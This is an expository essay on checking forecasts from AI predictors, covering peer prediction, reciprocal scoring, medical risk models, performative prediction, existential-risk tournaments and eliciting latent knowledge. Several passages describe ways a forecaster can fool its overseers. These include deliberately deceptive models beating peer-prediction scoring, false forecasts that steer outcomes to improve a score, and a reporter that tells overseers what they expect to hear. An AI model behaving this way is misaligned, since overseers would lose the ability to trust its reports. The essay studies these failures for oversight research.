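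Harmless noise can also make an AI system fail the test if the overseer compares its forecasts too often. Suppose the system's daily forecasts vary randomly by about 3 percentage points from run to run. This adds only 0.0009 to its Brier score, but each daily change adds 0.0018 to the expected movement, or 0.66 over a year. Comparing forecasts once a month reduces that to about 0.02. Forecasts can also change without any news when the model is updated, so the overseer should test each version separately.

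Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' movement exceeded their fall in uncertainty by 20%, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster with both faults could pass the test because the errors can cancel on average. The test also can't detect faulty revisions that start from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. And it can't show from one question that a forecaster moves too little. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% in steps of one percentage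 point has a total movement of only 0.005, but this is rational if, for example, a politician wins by getting through 50 days without a blunder.

The test's main weakness is that a forecaster who stays at 70% for years when the right answer is 30% passes until the outcome arrives, because the forecast shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty. A developer who trained a model only to pass this test could therefore succeed by teaching it to ignore the news.

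He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, adapted the idea to language models. They used a second model to estimate how strongly a model's answer favoured a claim at the start and end of its reasoning, then tested whether the starting point predicted the change. It shouldn't, but across many models and topics, models that began by favouring a claim tended to end up favouring it more. If the slope of this relationship is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average rise 3 points more than one that starts at 50%.

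The human forecasters had roughly the opposite fault, since their revisions tended to move back towards 50%. Models with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores where outcomes were available. The weakness here is that the second model had to infer probabilities from text, but random errors in reading the starting probability would make the slope look smaller, so they can't explain the result.

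### Predicting the other forecasters

Scoring forecasters against one another is meant to reward knowledge directly, whereas contradictions and revisions don't show whether a forecaster knows anything. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of the same name, in which organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the smaller the squared distance, the larger the prize. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report the result.

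Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group was told that a prize would go to the most accurate forecasters, a second that it would go to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's (reciprocal scoring), and a third that it would be awarded by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a broader measure that used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds as much improvement as rewarding accuracy directly.

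The participants were trying to match a panel already known to be good, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups of unknown quality predict each other. In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies. No outcome could settle most of these questions, because the country could follow only one course.

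Reciprocal scoring has several equilibria, some of them useless. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they agree. They win if they all work carefully and answer 500 million, but they also win if they all answer zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that one participant known to be diligent is enough to rule out the second equilibrium, provided that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping team members anonymous and adding more teams.

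These precautions don't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and they create a problem for overseeing a superhuman predictor. Suppose the panel gives an event a 10% chance and the AI system's correct estimate is 30%. Under the Brier score, the system's expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.25 for stating 10%. Under reciprocal scoring, the penalty is 0.04 for stating 30% and zero for stating 10%. The system therefore scores best by copying the panel, and the overseer never learns the system's own estimate. Karger and colleagues address private information by using teams so large that someone on the other team probably has it too. That can't work if the AI system's estimate depends on something no human forecaster can see.

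In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method for long-range questions that can't be scored objectively. It gives human forecasters a reason to work hard on such questions, which is a more modest aim than testing a predictor that outperforms them all.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction, an older family of methods, rewards informative answers and not just matching ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to evaluating and training language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, which may be much weaker, then works through these steps:

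1. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to give the answer it gave.
2. It reads the answer of another participant, the source, and estimates this again.
3. The source scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each source's scores.

The source scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 if reading its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, and ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 if reading it lowers the estimate to 10%. The two answers needn't agree, because someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess what mistake others will make.

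Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. No participant can then expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium rewards participants more. If starting beliefs differ, this still holds approximately with enough participants and experts.

In their training experiment, they made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth of its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. They measured accuracy against answer keys that were not used in training.

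Weak experts often detected deception better than strong ones. A strong expert can predict the target's answer unaided, so the source's answer makes little difference, whereas a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

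The method is promising for oversight but can fail badly. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceivers higher than the honest models. A much smaller expert still scored the honest models higher when there were two deceivers, but gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation for the method's successes, that honest answers score well only because they resemble one another. The method still worked with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They leave deliberate collusion as an open problem.

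Shared error is a more serious problem, because the proof covers only whether participants report what they believe, not whether their beliefs are true. Language models learn from much of the same text. If they have all absorbed the same false claim from it, an answer based on that claim will help the expert predict the other answers and will score well, however many participants there are.

The method also hasn't been shown to work on forecasts. Qiu and colleagues tested it on exam-style questions, where the correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that it works better where models' starting beliefs differ less. If so, it may work less well on questions about wars and elections, where those beliefs probably differ more.

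One recommended way to choose the expert is to try several on tasks with known answers. An overseer could try several on questions that resolve within weeks, and use peer prediction on forecasts for 2040 only if higher peer-prediction scores go with lower Brier errors on those questions. Even then, the models might share a mistake about the distant future that they don't make about next month.

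## Medical risk scores: late outcomes that treatment changes

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, so an overseer can compare a medical risk model's forecasts with outcomes. But some outcomes arrive years later, and doctors use the forecasts to choose treatments that change outcomes. Delay is the main difficulty with AI models that estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. With hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, outcomes arrive within days but depend on how doctors respond to the alert.

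### Predicting cancer from a normal mammogram

Two AI models, Mirai and Clairity Breast, estimate future cancer risk from a mammogram, even if a radiologist sees nothing wrong. Mirai uses the four X-ray images from a routine screening to estimate a risk for each of the next five years. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, its last step is an "additive-hazard layer", which adds up risk year by year so that the five-year risk can't be lower than the four-year risk. Clairity Breast gives a single five-year probability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in May 2025 under the name Allix5.

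Developers can test such a model without waiting five years by running it on mammograms that hospitals took more than five years ago and looking up what happened to each woman. Leaks are easier to prevent in this kind of backtest than in backtests on world events, because the developer can use hospitals whose records weren't used in training. FDA (2025) requires independent test data for models of this type, and Clairity tested its model at five sites that it hadn't used for training.

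### Patients who leave the record

Some women move away or stop attending before the five years are over. Statisticians call their records censored. Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram and 10 develop cancer within two years. Half of the other 990 then move away, and 15 of the 495 who stay develop cancer by the end of the fifth year. The overseer knows of 25 cancers but doesn't know whether the women who left developed cancer.

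| Treatment of the 495 women who left | Estimated five-year risk |
|---|---|
| Count them as healthy | 25/1,000 = 2.5% |
| Leave them out | 25/505 = 5.0% |
| Let those who stayed represent them | 40/1,000 = 4.0% |

Counting the missing women as healthy ignores any cancers they developed later. Leaving these women out makes the disease look more common than it is, because none of them had cancer when last seen.

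The last method is inverse-probability weighting. A woman who was healthy after two years had a one-half chance of staying in the record, so each of those who stayed counts twice. The 10 early cases count once, because nobody had left by then. The total is 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 cancers. In general, each woman with a known outcome gets a weight w of 1/G, where G is the probability of still being in the record when her outcome became known. The others get a weight of zero. The same weights work in the Brier score:

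BS = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Grand Challenge, a website that hosts contests for medical AI models, uses such weights in one of its scores and notes that the weights require independent censoring, meaning that women who leave have the same risk as similar women who stay. If those who left in the example had twice the risk, the true figure would be 5.5%, and no one could detect the error from the record.

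Another complication is that nobody observes when a cancer begins. If doctors find a tumour after six years and the woman's last clear mammogram was in year three, the cancer may or may not have started within five years. The FDA's summary of the Clairity study, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, calls such cases "ambiguous". The study gave each one a probability of having started within five years, instead of a yes or no.

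### What the FDA's test found

The Clairity study covered 77,511 exams of 44,112 women. It used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranked the women by risk. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every forecast leaves it unchanged. The study therefore also compared predicted with observed risk in ten equal groups.

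| | AUC | Predicted risk, highest tenth | Observed risk, highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 0.70 | 9.05% | 9.19% |
| Without current cancers | 0.66 | 8.65% | 5.73% |

Current cancers are those that doctors confirmed within 90 days of a suspicious reading of the same mammogram. There were 439, about a quarter of the cancers in the study. They count in the model's favor in the first row, although a doctor following up a suspicious reading has little need for a five-year forecast. For the women who would use the score, the model ranked risk less accurately, and its highest forecasts were about 50% too high. The overall figures don't show these problems because they include the current cancers, which almost exactly filled the gap between forecast and observed cases.

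The FDA accepted the exaggeration because guidelines already recommend extra screening or prevention at a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3%, so a woman with a score of 5.7% would get much the same advice as one with a score of 8.7%. The label still carries a warning that scores above 5% may considerably overstate the risk. This is a reasonable compromise for doctors who only check whether a score passes a threshold, but a woman deciding whether to take a preventive drug may care how high her risk is.

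The study's calibration test required Clairity to show that its model's errors were within limits set in advance, so a small sample made the test harder to pass. Under the Basel rule, by contrast, a bank's model stays in the green zone unless losses give evidence against it, so a small sample makes a bad model more likely to pass. The Clairity model's AUC for women with breast implants was 0.73, higher than the overall figure, but only 21 of their exams preceded a cancer, and the 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 0.87. According to the label, the model's effectiveness for these women is unproven.

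By the same standard, and with current cancers excluded, the study did not show acceptable calibration for Black, Asian or Hispanic women, or for any of its three age groups. Among Black women the AUC was 0.63, just below the study's target of 0.64, which came from traditional risk models. According to the FDA's summary, small samples and the number of tests may explain some of the failures.

Results for Mirai, a breast cancer risk model, show why one validation isn't enough. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index of 0.76–0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. This index extends the AUC to outcomes that occur at different times. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports 0.63 in Mexico, and 0.55 there on one manufacturer's machines. The interval around 0.55 is 0.4 to 0.7, too wide to conclude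 that the machines lowered the score.

AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients have begun to receive Clairity's scores, starting at BIDMC, a hospital in Boston. Giving patients the scores will make them harder to grade later. Women with high scores may have extra scans, which can find cancers that would otherwise have been found after the five years, making the scores look more accurate. If the women take preventive drugs, the scores will look too high. The FDA requires the company to monitor the model's performance, but comparing scores with outcomes can't separate these effects from a real change in accuracy.

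### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

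According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its use of billing codes as the ground truth for sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its alerts were for patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Depending on the health system, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. The new version's AUC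 was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only forecasts made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. This is better evidence of its value, because a warning is of little use when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

But the alerts may have influenced the outcomes. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as septic. This would favour the new version, because it triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background. Wong and colleagues point out that the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the switch. This is reassuring but not decisive, because doctors could have diagnosed more sepsis among flagged patients and less among the others, leaving the total unchanged.

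### A correct warning that looks wrong

Treatment can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 200 fall ill instead of 400. The model has helped prevent 200 cases, but an overseer who compares its forecasts with outcomes will conclude that it greatly overestimates risk.

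Treatment also makes the ranking look worse. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a 25% risk, below the alert threshold of 30%, so nobody treats them and 250 fall ill. These patients fall ill more often than the treated patients with the higher score. The AUC drops from 0.59 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

If the developer retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will learn to give the first group a 20% risk. That is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating these patients and 40% of them fall ill. The next retraining raises the forecast back to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

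Juan Perdomo and colleagues described the general form of this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Let f(p) be the chance that an event happens if the forecaster states p. The forecast is correct only if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still true after people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. No forecast is stable in the sepsis example, because f(p) is 20% for every forecast above the threshold and 40% for every forecast below it.

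### A harmful prediction that confirms itself

A stable forecast can be worse than an unstable one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer and decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

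Suppose that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive either way. The hospital used to treat everyone, and the model correctly learned 40% and 70%. Under the new policy, the first group no longer receives radiotherapy, and its survival falls to 20%. If the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. An overseer who tracks the AUC would think the model had improved, although its use has led to the deaths of one in five patients in the first group within six months.

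A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But if the developer responds by retraining the model, it will predict 20%, the hospital will keep withholding treatment, and 20% will survive. The forecast is then stable and perfectly calibrated, and it appears to justify withholding treatment, even though withholding treatment caused the 20% survival rate.

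The direction in which the AUC moves therefore can't show by itself whether a model did good or harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means for two groups of patients when the model is the only thing that changed:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
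| Nobody | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use made no difference to outcomes, either because doctors treated patients as before or because the change in treatment had no effect. Real hospitals rarely fit the table's assumptions, because they treat some patients in each group and change other practices at the same time. Even so, the result is a good reason to object, as van Amsterdam and colleagues do, to regulators' guidance that focuses on monitoring predictive performance.

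### Why proper scores stop rewarding honesty

Doctors cause the problem in these examples, and the model gains nothing from it. But a forecaster that knows its forecasts influence events can use that influence to improve its score. If the forecaster states probability p and the true chance is q, its expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the second term. If q depends on p, the forecaster can lower its penalty by making the outcome more predictable.

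*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts a bank run. Suppose the chance of a run is 35% plus half the forecast probability. A forecast of 70% is then correct, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If the system instead forecasts 100%, more customers panic and the chance rises to 85%. The forecast is now wrong by 15 points, but the expected penalty falls to 0.15, so the system gets a better expected score for a false forecast that makes a run more likely.

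Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this, where a correct forecast exists but another scores better. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. With two outcomes, a score can be designed to make this error as small as the overseer likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But its penalties then have to be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might be less accurate where the penalties are small. No proper score can make the error arbitrarily small in this way when there are three or more outcomes.

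There may also be more than one correct forecast. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected penalty, 0.09, so it provides no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

To avoid rewarding the system for influencing outcomes, developers can collect outcomes, treat them as fixed while adjusting the forecasts, then collect new outcomes and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a correct forecast without rewarding the system for choosing a convenient one. The system could still settle on 90% for the bank run by accident.

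Another solution is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. If two independent patients with the same true risk q receive the same forecast p and have outcomes y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. The term q(1 − q) is gone, so making the outcome more predictable no longer improves the score. However, this product measures only calibration, so a forecaster who gives every patient the average risk also gets a perfect score. It also needs at least two outcomes per forecast, which a hospital can supply but a single bank cannot.

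### Hiding some of the forecasts

The simplest way to remove a forecast's influence is to show it to no one. In silent running, a hospital calculates risk scores but hides them from doctors until it has compared them with outcomes. Clairity's test on old mammograms was in effect a silent run, since no doctor had seen the scores. But patients don't benefit from the model during a silent run. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

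A hospital that already uses a model can hide a random sample of its alerts instead. Suppose it hides 100 of 1,000 alerts for patients at 40% risk, and about 40% of those patients fall ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The hospital learns that the forecast was right and that the alerts work. But the margin of error on the 40% is about 10 points either way, and about 20 more patients fall ill than if the hospital had shown every alert. Halving the margin would require hiding 400 alerts, which would lead to about 80 additional cases instead of 20.

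This is hard to justify once doctors know that the alerts help. A hospital could limit the harm by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, but it would then learn nothing about patients at the highest risk. Doctors may also notice the illness themselves and treat patients whose alerts were hidden, so the comparison measures the risk under ordinary care, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to keep the model.

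Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the same device for a much more powerful AI system that only answers questions, known as an oracle. Their concern is that it might choose answers that manipulate its users. Occasionally, at random, the system's answer stays hidden, and an automated grader later scores it against what happened. If people do see the answer, the system's reward is zero. Its reward is therefore

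R = I × S

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it wasn't. The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what would happen in that case. It has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, publishing a prediction of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The published predictions would mislead an investor who wants to know the actual profit. But a doctor wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, and this method rewards the system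 for predicting that.

The method is slow. If the system hides one answer in 100, it takes 100,000 questions to grade 1,000 answers, and with five-year outcomes the grades arrive five years later. It also works only if people don't get the same information elsewhere. If they ask a second system whenever the first one's answer is hidden, the first will predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding the answer only in the system's internal model of the world. Users then see every answer, but the overseer has no hidden cases to check against real outcomes.

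### Predicting both choices, and testing the decision

If a hospital can't withhold alerts, the model can forecast the risk under each choice, such as 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Boeken and colleagues show that this removes the circularity if the forecast affects the outcome only through the treatment. Each forecast then has a correct answer, and the hospital can grade it on the patients for whom that choice was made.

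Doctors don't choose treatments at random, however. If the patients they leave untreated are mostly those who look well, perhaps only 25% of the untreated fall ill, and a correct forecast of 40% looks too high. Researchers can adjust for differences that the hospital recorded, such as age and blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression. And if doctors treat every flagged patient, researchers have no outcomes for checking the predicted risk without treatment.

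A forecaster can exploit that gap to improve its score. Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 10%, and doctors use whichever has the better forecast. With honest forecasts, they choose A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead forecasts that A never works, they choose B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The false forecast goes undiscovered because no one tries A.

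The hospital could prevent this by giving the less promising drug to a random 5% of patients and counting each of their outcomes 20 times. Outcomes from the other 95% would count slightly more than once. The false forecast for A would then reduce the forecaster's reward by as much as if everyone had received A. But some patients would receive a drug their doctors believe is worse. The hospital could instead base the forecaster's reward partly on how well patients do. That would discourage the forecaster from steering patients to the worse drug, but the hospital would have to be able to measure what it values.

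Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether using a model is safe. Researchers give a random selection of doctors or wards access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other patients in the trial. Because the trial measures the results of decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions, it can show that a poorly calibrated model saves lives or that an accurate one does harm, but not whether an individual forecast was right. Randomising whole wards keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group, but it requires more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

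Such trials suit sepsis alerts better than cancer scores. A trial needs about 80 high-risk patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis from 40% to 20%, if we ignore the similarity between patients on the same ward. For the same chance of detecting a fall in five-year cancer risk from 3% to 2.4%, it needs about 11,400 women in each group and at least five years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

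## Forecasts of catastrophe: predictions that come once

A forecast that humanity will die out by 2100 can't be tested in a trial, unlike a breast cancer score, whose trial would need more than 20,000 women. The forecast has only one outcome, which comes decades after the decisions that depended on the forecast, and if humanity does die out, nobody will be left to grade the forecast.

### The tournament of 2022

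The largest attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team, and the combined team debated again and revised its forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The Institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

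The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, including its readers' discussion, and from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
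|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Four months of argument changed few minds. The Institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, though, their estimates of extinction risk differed almost as much for nuclear war (a factor of 7) as for AI (a factor of 8). People who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap on AI probably reflects general views about how fragile the world is.

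The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When the Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its staff thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the Institute's research director says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". An overseer can at least check whether rewording a question changes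 an AI predictor's answer as much.

### What 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public.

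Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

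The AI results favour the experts, but it's hard to say by how much. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions weren't independent, because faster progress in language models explains most of the surprise on all four. The evidence is therefore probably closer in weight to a single question than to the odds of about 65 to 1 that come from multiplying the four ratios. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with a later 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had again underestimated it more than experts had.

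Being right about the speed of AI progress doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that such AI was coming.

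The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-run forecasts and found correlations close to zero. An overseer who wanted to side with the more accurate forecasters would have found them on both sides. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because scores on 38 questions, several of them closely related, contain a lot of luck, which would hide a modest relationship.

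Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use short-run records to judge forecasts of catastrophe, because the same rule would give every catastrophe a probability of zero. The rule did well partly because most of the unlikely events on the list didn't happen. A predictor can therefore build a good record by favouring the status quo, and we can't tell from the record whether it does so too much.

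### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose one predictor puts the risk of a disaster at 1% each time some hazardous activity takes place, and another puts it at 0.1%. The overseer starts with no preference between them. Each time the activity passes without a disaster, the odds in favour of the lower figure rise by a factor of

0.999 / 0.99 = 1.0091

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the overseer needs n independent cases without a disaster, where 1.0091ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln 1.0091, or about 331. If the activity takes place once a year, that takes more than three centuries.

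A single disaster would shift the odds towards the higher figure by a factor of ten (0.01/0.001 = 10), but only after the harm was done. If the higher figure is right, a disaster is also the likelier way to find out, because at a true risk of 1% the chance of getting through 331 cases without one is only 3.6%.

The tournament's forecasts are even harder to separate, because they cover one world over one period. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1, which is too small to sway someone who was undecided between them in 2022.

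### Borrowing a record from other questions

An overseer can still argue that a predictor with an excellent record on thousands of gradable questions deserves trust on a forecast of catastrophe. The argument requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. It also requires the predictor to behave the same way whether or not anyone can grade the answer.

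Natural extinction has a fairly good reference class. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping it out each year, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. Even this estimate is flawed, because only a species that survived can make it. For extinction caused by AI, the 300,000 years are almost irrelevant, since hardly any of them included AI. A forecaster could instead look at dangerous new technologies, or at species that met a more capable rival. These classes give very different answers, and no record of outcomes shows which is right.

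A track record can also fail to test small probabilities even when it contains many of them. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the average Brier penalty rises by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. That is about a thousandth of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions, so a tenfold error on rare events would barely change the overall score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive, and penalises this error about as heavily as a forecast of 58% when the true chance is 50%. An overseer who cares about rare disasters should also grade the predictor's small probabilities separately, pooling enough of them that some of the events will have happened.

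### When no grade will follow

People may forecast differently when they don't expect to see the outcome. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. But someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone was careless.

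Training could produce a similar difference in an AI system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

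Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" bases its answer on the predictor's internal picture of the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every training case, so their scores are identical. If a thief later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training cases made mistakes, the human simulator would score higher, because it would reproduce them.

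A forecaster trained on real outcomes is safer in one respect, because it learns from events rather than from someone's opinion, but somebody still has to record those events. A system that predicts what will happen and one that predicts what the news will report get the same score as long as the news is right. On a question about 2100, the system that predicts reports might give whatever answer seems plausible to people today, and no question with a known outcome would have revealed the difference.

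Christiano and colleagues present this as a possible failure and say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. The problem also has no simple fix. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a human viewer would find plausible.

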